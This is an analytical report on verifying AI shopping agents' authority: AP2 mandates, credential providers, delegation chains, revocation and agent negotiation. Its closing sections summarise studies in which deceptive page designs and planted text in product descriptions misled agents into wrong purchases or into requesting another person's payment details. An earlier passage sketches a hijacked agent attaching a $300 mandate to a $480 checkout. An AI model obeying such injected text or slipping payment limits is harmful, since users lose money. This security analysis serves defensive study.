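When the price of a listed product exceeds the user's limit, the credential provider catches it rather than the shop. Suppose the user approved Model 300 when it cost $290, and the shop now charges $480. The shop, product and quantity are all correct, and the shop has no price limit to check. In AP2's example of a purchase without the user present, the agent has to get a payment credential from the credential provider before it can complete the order. The provider compares the price of 48,000 cents with the user's maximum of 30,000 and refuses to issue the credential, and the shop may see only an abandoned basket.

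| Party | What it checks | The $480 order |
|---|---|---|
| Credential provider | Amount, payee, payment method and other payment limits | Fails: above $300 |
| Network, if it takes part | The same payment limits | Would fail |
| Merchant | Shop, product and quantity, and its own signed checkout | Would pass |
| Merchant payment processor | Whether the payment credential covers this checkout | Not reached |

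A hijacked agent might try to get around the credential provider by signing a payment mandate for $300 and attaching it to the $480 checkout. The credential provider would see an acceptable amount and a hash it can't read, so it would release a credential for $300. The processor would then have to notice that this credential doesn't cover a $480 charge. The user's limit is therefore secure only if both companies check properly.

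Hiding the limit from the merchant helps the user, since a shop that knows its customer will pay $300 has little reason to offer a lower price. But a shop can then follow every rule AP2 sets for merchants and still not know the limit.

In some arrangements, the limit does reach the merchant. A merchant that acts as its own payment processor or credential provider takes on that role's checks. Under UCP, the payment mandate also travels inside the payment token that the merchant forwards to its processor. Unless encryption prevents the merchant from reading the token, the $300 limit may pass through the merchant's computers. A user could then argue that the merchant had notice of the limit, much as if it had stored a credential without opening it. The merchant could reply that AP2 makes others responsible for reading the limit. No court appears to have decided this question.

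### When the provider signs for the user

AP2 allows two ways of signing the user's mandate. In the first, the user's wallet signs with the key for a digital credential that a bank or another issuer has already given the user. The shop needs to trust the issuer, and the user can give mandates to many agents with the same credential. In the second, the agent provider shows the limits in its own app, gets the user's consent and signs with the provider's key. The shop then needs a list of providers it trusts.

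Relying on the provider is simpler because users don't need to obtain a credential first. The sample open mandates in AP2's documentation work this way, with a key labelled "agent-provider-key-1". But such a mandate proves only that the provider says the user agreed. If a fault in the provider's app records $500 when the user approved $300, the signature will still be valid. AP2 requires the provider to keep its signing key away from the agent and to sign only through the trusted surface, but a shop can't inspect the provider's systems.

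The proof is weakest when the agent's provider is also the credential provider, because one company then turns the user's words into a limit, displays it, signs it and later decides whether a payment exceeds it. The payment network might check the limit independently, but only if it takes part. A mistake by that company could easily go unnoticed until the user reads the card statement.

A provider's signature still has some value to the shop, because the provider can't plausibly deny having made the statement, but it doesn't make the statement the user's own. The English cases on human agents suggest that the shop would also want evidence that the user had agreed to let the provider speak for them.

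### Using one permission twice

Suppose the user has approved two shops, and the agent orders a $280 pair of headphones from one and a $290 pair from the other under the same open mandates. Each shop finds an approved product in its basket, and each payment is under $300. The user wanted one pair but has paid $570 for two.

AP2 forbids this. After presenting a mandate, the agent must not present another until it receives a signed rejection. But it is odd to rely on the agent to obey this rule, since AP2's designers regard it as a possible attacker. They address this by having ordinary code control the agent's signing key and keep the receipts where the language model can't tamper with them. That should work if the agent provider builds it well, but again the shop can't tell whether it has.

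Under AP2, credential providers, networks and processors "MAY reject multiple overlapping Mandates", so they can skip this check and still comply. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of AP2 version 0.2, uses its own security model, which requires verifiers to reject a closed mandate that has already been used and to allow reuse of an open one only within its limits. That is a better rule than AP2's rule for overlapping mandates.

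Neither shop could enforce it alone, because neither sees the other's order. The credential provider is in a better position because the agent has to ask it for both payments. It could record each open payment mandate it accepts and refuse a further payment unless the mandate allows repeated use. This would still fail if the user had approved cards held by two credential providers, because each would see only one payment.

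Before version 0.2 appeared, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay tested a related problem in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026). They pointed out that an agent may send the same mandate twice for innocent reasons, such as retrying after a timeout, and that a thief may find a valid mandate in a company's debugging logs. They argued that AP2 didn't then require verifiers to ensure that each mandate worked only once, or to confirm at the moment of payment that it was being used with the intended merchant.

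Lan and colleagues compared two verifiers in a simulation. The baseline checked only the mandate's signature and expiry time. The stricter verifier also checked that the task, agent, merchant and permitted action matched the mandate, and recorded a one-time value to prevent the mandate from being reused. The baseline stopped none of the attacks, and the stricter verifier stopped all of them. When they tested the two additional checks separately, the one-time value stopped only repeated use in the same setting, and the matching check stopped only use at another merchant.

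These results are less striking than they seem, because the attacks were designed to exploit missing checks and the researchers built the baseline without those checks. Version 0.2 has also since tied each closed mandate more firmly to one signed checkout, so a thief can't simply use it at another shop. The more useful finding is that the checks take little time and memory. The stricter verifier took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second, and its record of used values needed at most about 12 megabytes. Performance is therefore a weak reason to leave single use optional.

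A record of one-time values would not stop the agent from buying two pairs of headphones, because the agent signs a new closed mandate for each order. The verifier also has to track use of the open mandate.

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that puts this duty on the payment side. Like the scheme Zhou and Zhang recommend, it reserves part of the spending limit before approving a payment. It then issues a credential for that exact transaction, and the payment system uses up the credential when it pays. Its authors are executives of ChainIT, which sells the technology, and the paper reports no results from real payments. The design is still sounder than trusting the agent to stop after one purchase.

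### What the user cannot put in a mandate

AP2's published limits cover merchants, products, payment methods, amounts, payment dates and repeated use. Someone buying headphones may also care whether they are new or refurbished, whether they will arrive by Friday, and whether the shop accepts returns. AP2 has no published limit on the delivery date. In its sample checkout, the shop's signed terms include 30-day returns, but no published limit lets the user require them.

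Even the product limit is narrower than most people's instructions, because it uses identifiers for particular products and can't express "any over-ear headphones". Mehrotra's description of version 0.1 included product categories among the conditions a user might set, but version 0.2 has no published limit for them. The agent therefore has to find suitable products before the user signs, or leave out the product limit and rely on the limits on shop and amount. In that case, a $250 coffee grinder from the approved shop would pass.

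Anyone can define a new type of limit by giving it a unique name, a format and a rule for checking it. But a shop that doesn't recognize the limit has to treat it as failed, since ignoring it would defeat its purpose. So if someone uses a new limit to require 30-day returns, few shops may be able to complete the order without going back to the user. A new limit becomes useful only after many shops have added it to their software.

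Some useful conditions depend on circumstances outside the order itself. A draft for Verifiable Intent, a system closely related to AP2, proposes limits based on, for example, whether a trading venue is open or an account contains enough money. Individual authors submitted the draft to the IETF, the internet standards body.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google, in March 2026. Verifiable Intent links the user's identity, the user's instructions and the agent's resulting purchase in a single record, according to *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026). Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* describes the specification as a draft, version 0.1. The specification uses the same signed format as AP2's mandates, with selective disclosure, and arranges the evidence in three layers.

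| Layer | What it contains | Nearest part of AP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The card issuer's signed statement linking the user to a card | The user's credential, which is optional in AP2 |
| Intent | The limits, signed by the user | The open mandates |
| Action | The purchase the agent made | The closed mandates |

The identity layer lasts about a year, according to the website Legal Context Protocol, so the user doesn't need a new one for every purchase. The identity layer is also the main difference from AP2, under which a shop may accept an agent provider's signature in place of the user's. In Verifiable Intent, the user signs the limits and the card issuer vouches for the user's identity, so the shop has evidence from someone other than the agent's provider. The shop still has to trust that the screen showed the user the same $300 that the software recorded.

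The intent layer adds little to the limits a user can set under AP2. The IETF draft describes almost the same types, which cover what the agent buys, how much it spends and which credential it uses. It describes none for returns or delivery dates.

Kaushik sees the two systems as complementary, with AP2 coordinating the companies involved in a purchase and Verifiable Intent supplying evidence that each can check. If the card issuer is one of them, it could compare a $480 charge with the user's limit before approving it. Fourez planned to build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay, Mastercard's service for purchases by agents, in the months after the launch.

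### Standards work and actual use

Google and Mastercard have both given their designs to the FIDO Alliance, which on April 28 called them initial contributions to a future standard for purchases by agents (FIDO Alliance, 2026). The alliance says members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group working on it, so the two largest Western card networks both have a say in the result. A separate group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how agents authenticate themselves.

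This step did not make AP2 or Verifiable Intent a FIDO standard. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* explains that the payments group will evaluate and further develop both designs, so the details of mandates may change. In September, the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, was still urging the industry to establish open standards, in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026).

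EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for payment cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported that the framework is meant to let the companies in a card payment find out what the consumer authorized, which they do not routinely share today. McConvey reported in September that Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are trying to make their systems work together (*Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). A shop that adopts one format now may have to support another later.

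There is little evidence that anyone uses mandates for real purchases on a large scale. Aviv and colleagues could find no complete public deployment of AP2 for their August paper, so they built their own system to test. AP2's sample programs use simulated payment companies. PayPal's 2025 announcement mostly described how the company could use AP2, including possible trials of payment mandates.

*Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) cites Meta's statement that 10 million people in the United States downloaded its Muse agent in 40 days, and that shopping was its most common use. Those figures don't show how many purchases came with a mandate, but Forter's finding that most agent orders arrive through ordinary web pages suggests very few did. A shop that installs AP2's checks today can still expect most of its agent customers to arrive without a signed limit.

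## Checking agents that act for companies or through other agents

A mandate to buy headphones records what one user told one agent. A company's permission is harder to check, because the company acts only through people, gives them different powers, and may have several agents spending from one budget. An agent may also hand part of its task to another agent, and the seller then deals with software that the company never instructed.

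### How sellers check a human buyer

A seller that gets a large order from an unfamiliar company usually checks the company register first, which shows that the company exists and often who its directors are. For a very large contract, the seller may ask for a board resolution, a record of the directors' decision that names who can sign. For smaller purchases, companies give their staff signing limits. A team leader might be allowed to approve up to $5,000 and a finance director up to $100,000. The seller sees a purchase order, a numbered document from the buyer's purchasing system that states the goods and the price, but rarely sees these limits.

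Sellers don't legally have to check everything. Under section 40 of the UK's Companies Act 2006, a seller acting in good faith doesn't have to ask whether the company's constitution limits its directors' powers. Apparent authority covers many purchases by more junior staff, because a company that appoints a purchasing manager leads sellers to expect that this person can place ordinary orders.

Much of this evidence disappears when an agent places the order. The agent has no job title, and the seller can't call it back through the company's switchboard. The purchase order may also be weaker evidence. In many companies one employee requests a purchase and another approves it, so the order number suggests that two people looked at it. If an agent fills in the request and the purchasing system approves it automatically, the number shows only that the software ran. Blackburn and colleagues point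 out that controls on human buyers fail too, for example when a supplier's bank details change after somebody has approved the invoice. When an agent does the buying, there may be no person involved who could notice such a change.

### The company's authority record

Blackburn and colleagues' Provable Authority protocol, published in September 2026, starts with a record of who may act for the company, for what purpose and within what limits. In their example, Acme's record lets Jane, the finance director, approve payments of up to $100,000, but those above $25,000 need a second approver. Jane may authorize a purchasing agent to pay approved cloud-service suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent can't pass this authority on. It can prepare a larger payment, but people have to approve it.

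A signed copy of Jane's grant proves what she allowed and when, but she may have lowered the limit since. The protocol checks the current record whenever somebody relies on the agent's authority. It can use a saved copy of the record's status only if the copy is recent enough for both the transaction's risk and the company's policy. A saved copy might be enough for a routine payment to a known supplier, but a new supplier or a changed bank account requires a live check. Other evidence, such as a sanctions screening, has its own maximum age.

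The software then computes a fingerprint of the exact transaction, including the amount, payee and destination account, and ties human approvals to that fingerprint. If a fraudster changes the bank account after Jane approves a $60,000 transfer, the fingerprint changes and her approval no longer counts. Her approval of one large payment also doesn't change the agent's own $5,000 limit.

Once the checks and approvals are complete, the system issues a single-use credential that expires within minutes. Before sending the money, the payment software rebuilds the fingerprint from the actual instruction and compares it with the original.

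This protects the buyer better than the seller. Companies often buy on credit, so a supplier may ship in December and get paid in January. Blocking an unauthorized payment in January is too late for that supplier, which needed the check when it accepted the order. The protocol could in principle cover orders too, but its detailed rules are for payments. Its users also have to trust ChainIT's signing keys and status service. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol can't help when a properly authorized person approves a fraudulent invoice, and that its records don't guarantee a contract is enforceable.

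### Three orders against one limit

Suppose a company lets three agents buy office equipment, with a limit of $25,000 per order and a combined limit of $50,000 a month. At the start of the month, they place orders of $20,000, $20,000 and $15,000 with different suppliers at the same moment. If the company's system checks each order alone, it finds $50,000 available each time and approves all three, so the company spends $5,000 more than its monthly limit.

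The company can prevent this by reserving the money for each order before it considers the next, as an airline would with a customer's limit.

| Order | Available if checked alone | Result | Available with reservations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, $20,000 | $50,000 | Approved | $50,000 | Approved |
| Second agent, $20,000 | $50,000 | Approved | $30,000 | Approved |
| Third agent, $15,000 | $50,000 | Approved | $10,000 | Refused |
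| Total spent | | $55,000 | | $40,000 |

The result depends on the order in which the requests arrive. If the $15,000 request came second, it would succeed and leave only $15,000, so the system would refuse the other $20,000 order. A company that cares which purchase goes through has to set priorities, since the reservation system only checks whether enough money is left. If an agent reserves $20,000 and then abandons the purchase, the other agents can't use that money until the reservation expires. A short expiry time shortens the wait, but the reservation may then lapse before a supplier that needs two days can confirm its stock.

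None of the three suppliers could have spotted the overspending, because each saw only its own order. The company, or a service working for it, has to keep the running total. A supplier can at most ask for signed proof that the company has reserved money for this order. A supplier that receives no such proof and sees no sign of a shared limit is in much the same legal position as a shop that never saw the $300 limit on the headphones. It can probably hold the company to an ordinary purchase if the company itself gave the impression that the agent could buy.

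Suppliers are better placed to notice a split order. An agent that wants $40,000 of equipment could stay under a $25,000 limit by placing two $20,000 orders. If both orders reach the same supplier on the same afternoon, and the supplier knows about the limit, it has reason to ask questions.

### Credentials for companies and their staff

A supplier still needs to know that the company's record comes from that company, and that Jane is its finance director. The nearest thing to a worldwide company number is the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis. *The Know-Your-Business Business* (Birch, 2026) explains that each code links to the company's legal name, address, registration and owners, and that the company must renew this information every year. Just over three million codes exist, while one commercial database tracks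 more than 625 million businesses, so roughly one business in 200 has a code. Most holders have one because a regulation requires it.

Anyone can copy an LEI from a public database, so quoting one proves nothing about the sender. The verifiable LEI, or vLEI, addresses this with digital signatures. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which runs the LEI system, approves issuers that check a company and give it a signed credential. Further credentials can then link named people to their roles in the company, either official positions such as chief executive or roles the company defines, such as buyer for a particular warehouse. Jane could use hers to sign the agent's permission, so that the supplier could trace the agent to Jane and Jane to Acme. But a credential that lists her as finance director doesn't by itself show that she can approve $100,000. The company would have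 to put her signing limit in a credential too, or let suppliers query its authority record.

GLEIF has been promoting this use, and in September 2026 it published a paper on company identity in payments by agents (McConvey, 2026, *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*). Use seems to be at the pilot stage. *JV including Toppan wins subsidy for PoC to use vLEIs* (Burt, 2026) reported that month that a Japanese joint venture had won a subsidy for a trial in Osaka Prefecture, where vLEIs would simplify the business checks needed for a form of trade finance. *GLEIF qualifies TrustAsia as vLEI Issuer* (Asset Servicing Times) reports that a newly approved issuer plans to explore signed PDFs and labels showing where digital content came from. Neither project involves a seller checking a company's shopping agent.

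In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a European Business Wallet, in which companies could hold official documents, sign and seal them electronically, and record who may represent them. Public authorities would have to accept it. The wallet could matter more to ordinary suppliers than the vLEI because it is meant for businesses of every size, rather than mainly those that financial regulators require to have a legal entity identifier. But the European Parliament and the EU's member states have to adopt the regulation before companies can rely on the wallet, and a supplier outside the EU might still lack software to read its credentials.

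### Passing permission from one agent to another

A purchasing agent may use other agents, for example one that specializes in the headphone market and another that places orders. Each should receive only the part of the permission that its task requires, which engineers call attenuation. An agent may narrow the permission it passes on but never widen it.

Suppose a company's permission passes through three links:

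| Link | Who grants it to whom | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company to its purchasing agent | Office equipment, up to $20,000, until December 31 |
| 2 | The purchasing agent to an audio specialist | Headphones and headsets, up to $3,000, until December 11 |
| 3 | The audio specialist to an ordering agent | One pair of headphones from Shop Example, up to $300, today |

If the ordering agent tries to buy the $480 headphones, the shop should refuse, because the agent received only $300 of the company's $20,000 limit. If the audio specialist had written $5,000 into the third link, that link would be invalid because the specialist had only $3,000 to give. *AgentCap* (2026), a design for controlling agents' permissions, treats an attempt to widen permission as malformed, so the system doesn't consider whether to grant it.

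Narrowing each grant doesn't keep total spending within a shared limit. The purchasing agent could give ten specialists $3,000 each. Every grant would be well below the $20,000 limit, but together they would allow $30,000 of spending. The company still has to reserve money for each order.

An agent also needs permission to delegate. Acme's record forbids its agent from delegating, so even a properly narrowed grant from that agent would be invalid. Similarly, in American agency law, section 3.15 of the Restatement lets a human agent appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so.

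### What the last seller has to verify

The seller at the end of a chain may know neither the ordering agent nor the specialist that hired it. Several recent designs set out what it should check, and they differ mainly in detail. Between them, they suggest that a seller should confirm the following:

1. A person or company that the seller can identify signed the first link and had the power to grant it.
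2. The agent that received each link granted the next, with no gaps.
3. Every signature is valid, and each link is tied to the ones before it, so nobody can swap or insert a link.
4. Each agent had permission to delegate, and the chain is no longer than the rules allow.
5. No link allows more than the one before it.
6. No link has expired, and nobody has withdrawn one.
7. The agent placing the order holds the private key for the last link, and the order is within that link's limits.

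*SentinelAgent* (2026), a design for US federal agencies, requires the chain to start with a human user, which would exclude a purchase that a company's system starts on a schedule. *AgentCap* requires every link to be valid at the same moment and forbids the seller from relying on an earlier check, because otherwise an agent could keep buying after the company had withdrawn the first link.

Valid signatures on every link may not show that each agent confirmed its part in the chain. The first version of *HDP* (2026), a protocol for tracing agents' actions back to a person, signs every link with the original issuer's key. The seller can therefore detect later changes to the chain but has no separate signature from each agent. For links between companies, *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) proposes that both companies authorize the link,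 so that neither can claim the other's agent as its delegate without the other's agreement.

These checks add little delay. Liu and Yu measured 0.02 to 0.5 milliseconds per link to check the chain on a laptop. In a small test with real agent software, tasks averaged 813 milliseconds with the signed evidence and 771 without it. Preserving the meaning of the user's authorization is harder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that after several links an action can be properly authenticated yet detached from what the user originally authorized. The survey finds that early proposals broadly agree on keeping the whole chain and narrowing the authority at each step, but that there is no settled way to describe a task precisely enough for software and clearly enough for users.

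### Withdrawing one link

If the purchasing agent withdraws the audio specialist's permission, the ordering agent should lose the permission that came through the specialist. The ordering agent may also work for the company's travel agent, though, and cutting it off completely would stop work that the company still wants done. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly which agents should lose authority. They treat delegations as a network in which an agent keeps a permission as long as one unbroken path still connects it to a trusted starting point. In their notation:

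`agents that lose authority = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})`

G is the network, e is the withdrawn link, and reach means all the agents connected to a starting point by an unbroken path. The backslash means "without". The software lists the agents that had authority before the withdrawal and removes those that still have it afterwards. The agents left on the list are those whose paths all went through the withdrawn link.

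Simpler methods cancel too many agents or too few. If the software cancels everything below the withdrawn link, it also stops agents that have permission from elsewhere. If it cancels only the agents inside one company, it can miss an agent at another company whose only authority came through that link.

Liu and colleagues tested these methods on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a tool for building systems of agents. In 320 withdrawals, the affected agent still had another source of permission. VERA left it working every time, while the method that cancels everything below the link always stopped it. In a wider set of 1,960 withdrawals, the method confined to one company missed all 880 cases in which an agent elsewhere should have lost authority. VERA scored perfectly, but its definition was also the standard for a correct answer. The researchers set up the workflows themselves,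 using real software, so the test shows that simpler methods can fail badly but not how often they would in ordinary use.

When several links are withdrawn at once, checking each withdrawal separately can also miss agents that lose authority. Suppose the ordering agent has the same permission from both the purchasing agent and the travel agent. Withdrawing either link alone changes nothing, because the other still grants the permission. A program that checks each withdrawal separately will therefore report no loss of authority, even though withdrawing both links removes the ordering agent's permission. In Liu and colleagues' tests on random networks, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of group withdrawals.

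VERA doesn't fit every company rule. It requires only one remaining source of permission, but Acme requires two approvers for payments above $25,000. If one approver withdraws, the other's approval shouldn't be enough to authorize the payment. Liu and colleagues say that such rules need a different definition.

A seller handling a single order has a simpler task. It should refuse the chain of permissions an agent presents if anyone has withdrawn a permission in it. If the agent also has permission from another source, it can present that chain instead.

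The seller also has to learn that the company has withdrawn its permission, and VERA leaves notifying the seller to other systems. *AIP* (2026), another protocol for chains of agents, relies mainly on credentials that last less than an hour. To estimate how many actions an agent could take after a withdrawal, Liu and colleagues suggest adding the credential's lifetime to the delay in spreading the news, then multiplying by how often the agent acts. An agent that places 20 orders an hour, with a one-hour credential and a six-minute delay, could place up to 22 orders after the withdrawal. That may be tolerable for office supplies, but $20,000 orders justify a live check. Zhou and Zhang add that an agent further down the chain may keep working after the agent that gave it the task has changed its plan, so the company also has to stop work already under way.

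### Responsibility along the chain

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, focuses more on who is responsible for the result. When one agent hires a second and the second hires a third, the first usually has no agreement with the third and may be unable to monitor it. Under the proposal, each agent would check the work of the agent it hired and pass a signed report up the chain. Each agent would also be responsible for that work, so it couldn't excuse a failure by blaming its subcontractor.

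They also worry that every agent in a long chain may pass along a slightly wrong instruction because nothing in it looks forbidden. Attenuation can't prevent this, since a misunderstood task may still be within every limit. They propose building agents that notice when a permitted instruction is ambiguous in context, and then question whoever gave it or ask a person to check.

A long chain of agents also makes it hard to say who should be held responsible for a bad result, and a user can't reasonably be expected to audit an agent several links away. The paper proposes points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for fresh authority. This is sensible, but only the company behind the agent could pay a claim, and a seller can't assume that the company has agreed to do so. The paper also doesn't test its framework.

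AP2, the main open protocol for signed purchases, doesn't yet cover chains of agents. Version 0.2 says that one shopping agent could conceptually delegate a mandate to another but leaves this outside the specification. An open mandate names the key of the agent that may use it, so a second agent with its own key can't complete the purchase. The second agent can find the headphones, but the first has to sign for them, or the user has to approve a new mandate. Sharing the first agent's key would technically work, but the shop could no longer tell which agent had acted.

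### What two negotiating agents should exchange

When a company's agent bargains with a seller's agent, each side needs proof of the other's authority. Suppose the buyer's agent may spend up to $3,000 on 40 headsets. The list price is $85 each, and the seller's agent may discount that by up to 15%, so the lowest total it may offer is $2,890. An offer of $2,600 would exceed its authority, and the buyer would be unwise to rely on it, because an agent can't establish its own authority by making an offer.

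When two companies' agents negotiate, each should first prove that it may negotiate this kind of deal, and prove only at the end that its company accepts the exact terms. Showing each other their full permissions at the start would ruin the negotiation, because each side would know how far the other could go.

Current protocols do little to help agents agree on the terms of a task. Tomašev and colleagues examined A2A, an open protocol that agents use to find each other and hand over tasks, and found no structured way to settle scope, cost and liability before work begins. Agents can discuss these in ordinary language, but a later reader may struggle to tell a suggestion from an offer. Human negotiators often mark their drafts "subject to contract" for this reason. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents use signed bids with a price and an expiry time, and agree in advance on what will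 count as proof that the work is complete.

Combining these ideas with the checks on company buyers gives a workable sequence:

1. Each agent identifies itself and its company, and shows that the company lets it negotiate purchases or sales of this kind.
2. Both sides agree that no message binds either company until both have signed the same final terms.
3. The seller's agent sends a complete signed offer, with the goods, quantity, total price, delivery date, returns and expiry time, and proof that its company allows those terms.
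4. The buyer's agent obtains its company's approval of that exact offer, including a reservation of the money, and returns a signed acceptance containing the offer's fingerprint.
5. The seller's software checks the acceptance and returns a signed receipt.

The companies should agree on the second step before their agents meet, since an agent might have no authority to agree to it. In countries that enact it, UNCITRAL's model law would recognize an agreed procedure for deciding whose act an automated message is. The expiry time in the third step protects the seller, which commits itself before the buyer does. Without one, the buyer's agent could delay answering the $2,890 offer while using the price to bargain elsewhere.

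This would be excessive for a single pair of headphones at a fixed price. The shop's signed checkout already serves as the offer, and the closed mandate and receipt cover the remaining steps.

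## Purchases that pass every check and are still wrong

An agent can prove whom it works for, stay within the user's signed limits, pay with a valid card and still buy the wrong thing. A seller can often check whether the agent had permission to spend the money, but it usually hasn't seen the user's request, so it can't check whether the purchase matches what the user wanted.

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines a user who asks an agent to plan a family holiday for at most $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that quietly drops the checked bags. The user authorized every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, but the trip is nothing like the one the user asked for.

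Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who also runs an AI company, published the example in November 2026, a week after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI's agents can now pay merchants, but users must still approve each purchase. Wagman expects this requirement to disappear, because an agent that needs approval every time does little more than speed up checkout.

If the user had named the right weekend, the agent probably had no actual authority to book the wrong one. The airline could probably still rely on apparent authority if the user had connected the agent to an account there. Signed limits don't change this much. In their security model for AP2, Aviv and colleagues require sellers and payment companies to enforce a mandate's limits, but they don't assume those limits reflect what the user wanted.

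### Why the order comes out wrong

Wrong purchases have several causes, and most of them look the same to the seller.

| Cause | What the seller could see | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction was vague | An ordinary order | A question from the agent before it ordered |
| The agent misread the instruction | The order, but not the instruction | A signed limit on the detail the agent got wrong, such as the travel dates |
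| The mandate was broader than the request | A valid mandate that covers the order | The user's own review of the limits before signing |
| The user approved without reading | A genuine approval | A confirmation screen that highlights anything unusual |
| Text on a page misled the agent | The page, if the seller wrote or hosts it | Limits on items and price, in some cases |
| The agent provider favored a paying seller | An order within every limit, and any fee the seller itself paid | No check on the order; only disclosure or outside testing |

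The airline in Wagman's example would see a booking for a real weekend at a price within the budget. It couldn't tell whether the user had forgotten to give the dates, the agent had confused them, or the agent provider's software had left them out of the mandate. The dropped bags are a different case. The airline's agent proposed that change, so the airline knew it was removing them, but not that the family needed them.

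### How often agents misunderstand a request

Agents do worst with wishes that users don't state outright. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested seven models on 662 shopping tasks based on real Amazon products. The request stated some of the shopper's wishes and hinted at others. The agent could find more in a profile, but had to ask the right question to learn the rest. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose a correct product in 57.1% of tasks, and the weakest, a small Qwen model, in 19.5%.

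GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of the requirements stated in the request but only about 70% of those it had to find in the profile or learn by asking. Across all seven models, average accuracy was 51.8% when the request left at most one wish implicit and 27.2% when it left three or more. GPT-5.4 asked a question in every task, nearly always at the start, but did no better on the implicit wishes than models that searched first and seldom asked. Du and colleagues designed the tasks to be difficult, so agents probably make fewer mistakes on everyday orders.

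Agents have far less trouble with simple, explicit limits. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents a page of eight products and told them to stay within a budget or choose a particular color or brand. The newest models almost never failed in 50 trials of each combination of task and product category. They were less reliable when they weren't told what to look for. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical alternatives, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. When one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials.

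These results suggest that an agent told to spend at most $300 on headphones is more likely to buy an unsuitable pair for $280 than to buy a pair for $480. A signed price limit would not prevent the $280 purchase. But budgets may be harder to keep in a negotiation. *The Automated but Risky Game*, a 2025 study of agents bargaining with each other, set some buyers' budgets below the seller's cost, so the right result was no deal. It warns that agents that fail to follow such budget instructions can cause serious losses for buyers and sellers.

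Agents also have trouble finding a shop's terms. In *ShopGym* (2026), GPT-5 found the exact product every time on real shopping sites, but it succeeded in only 44.4% of tasks that involved looking up a returns policy and 11.1% of those involving a shipping policy. An agent that can't find the returns policy can't reliably avoid nonrefundable goods. However, *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that a task on a live site may fail because of the site's own restrictions or missing information as well as the agent's limits.

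### Pages that steer agents

Many shopping sites use designs that push people toward choices they didn't intend, such as preselected extras or false urgency. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested six agents on 700 tasks with such designs, 600 on generated sites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. On the generated sites, the designs worked on agents in 60% to 79% of attempts, compared with 31% for people. Without the designs, the agents completed nearly every task and never produced the unwanted result.

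Cuvin and colleagues report that larger models and models that reasoned longer were easier to mislead. The pattern isn't uniform, since GPT-5 did somewhat better than the older GPT-4o in their main comparison. But a shop has no reason to assume that a more capable agent is harder to mislead.

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) gave five agents 45 shopping tasks and introduced seven kinds of deception, including items nobody had requested and totals 20% higher than the listed prices justified. With only a general warning that websites might be untrustworthy, all five agents proceeded to checkout every time they reached a basket with either of these two problems.

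Shi and colleagues then gave the agents explicit rules, including one to check the basket for extras and another to check that the total added up. The agents now went ahead with unwanted extras in 11% to 27% of cases, but they still accepted 75% to 100% of the inflated totals. One drawback of the rules was that GPT-5.1 completed only 9% of its purchases in the tests with extras, down from 53% with the general warning.

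Ordinary software is better suited to these checks. AP2's product limit would reject an extra item the user hadn't approved, and a $300 limit would stop a $260 pair of headphones whose total had grown to $312. But the same 20% increase would bring a $200 pair to $240, which is within the limit. Somebody would have to compare the total with the listed prices to notice it.

Sellers can also influence agents without deceiving them. Allouah and colleagues had an AI system study sales data and then make small changes to product descriptions. In a quarter of the experiments, a single round of edits significantly increased how often agents chose the product. The average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the agent. A product's position on the page also affected the choice, even when the researchers told the agent to ignore it. An agent that chooses a pair of headphones because of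 its description is still within its limits, and the user may never learn that different wording would have changed the purchase.

### Attacks on signed purchases

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) misled a shopping agent that used AP2. They built the agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten ordinary trials, it never ranked an irrelevant product first. After they planted misleading text in a product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six the choice clearly contradicted the request. The mandates remained valid throughout. The researchers tested only one shopping request, so the result shows that the attack is possible but is weak evidence of how often it would work.

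A larger study from September, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026), tested the sample software for AP2 version 0.2. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, misleading text made the agent request another person's payment details in 45 of 50 trials and corrupted the basket in 28 of another 50. Both attacks leave evidence that software can check, such as a request for the wrong account or a price that differs from the listing.

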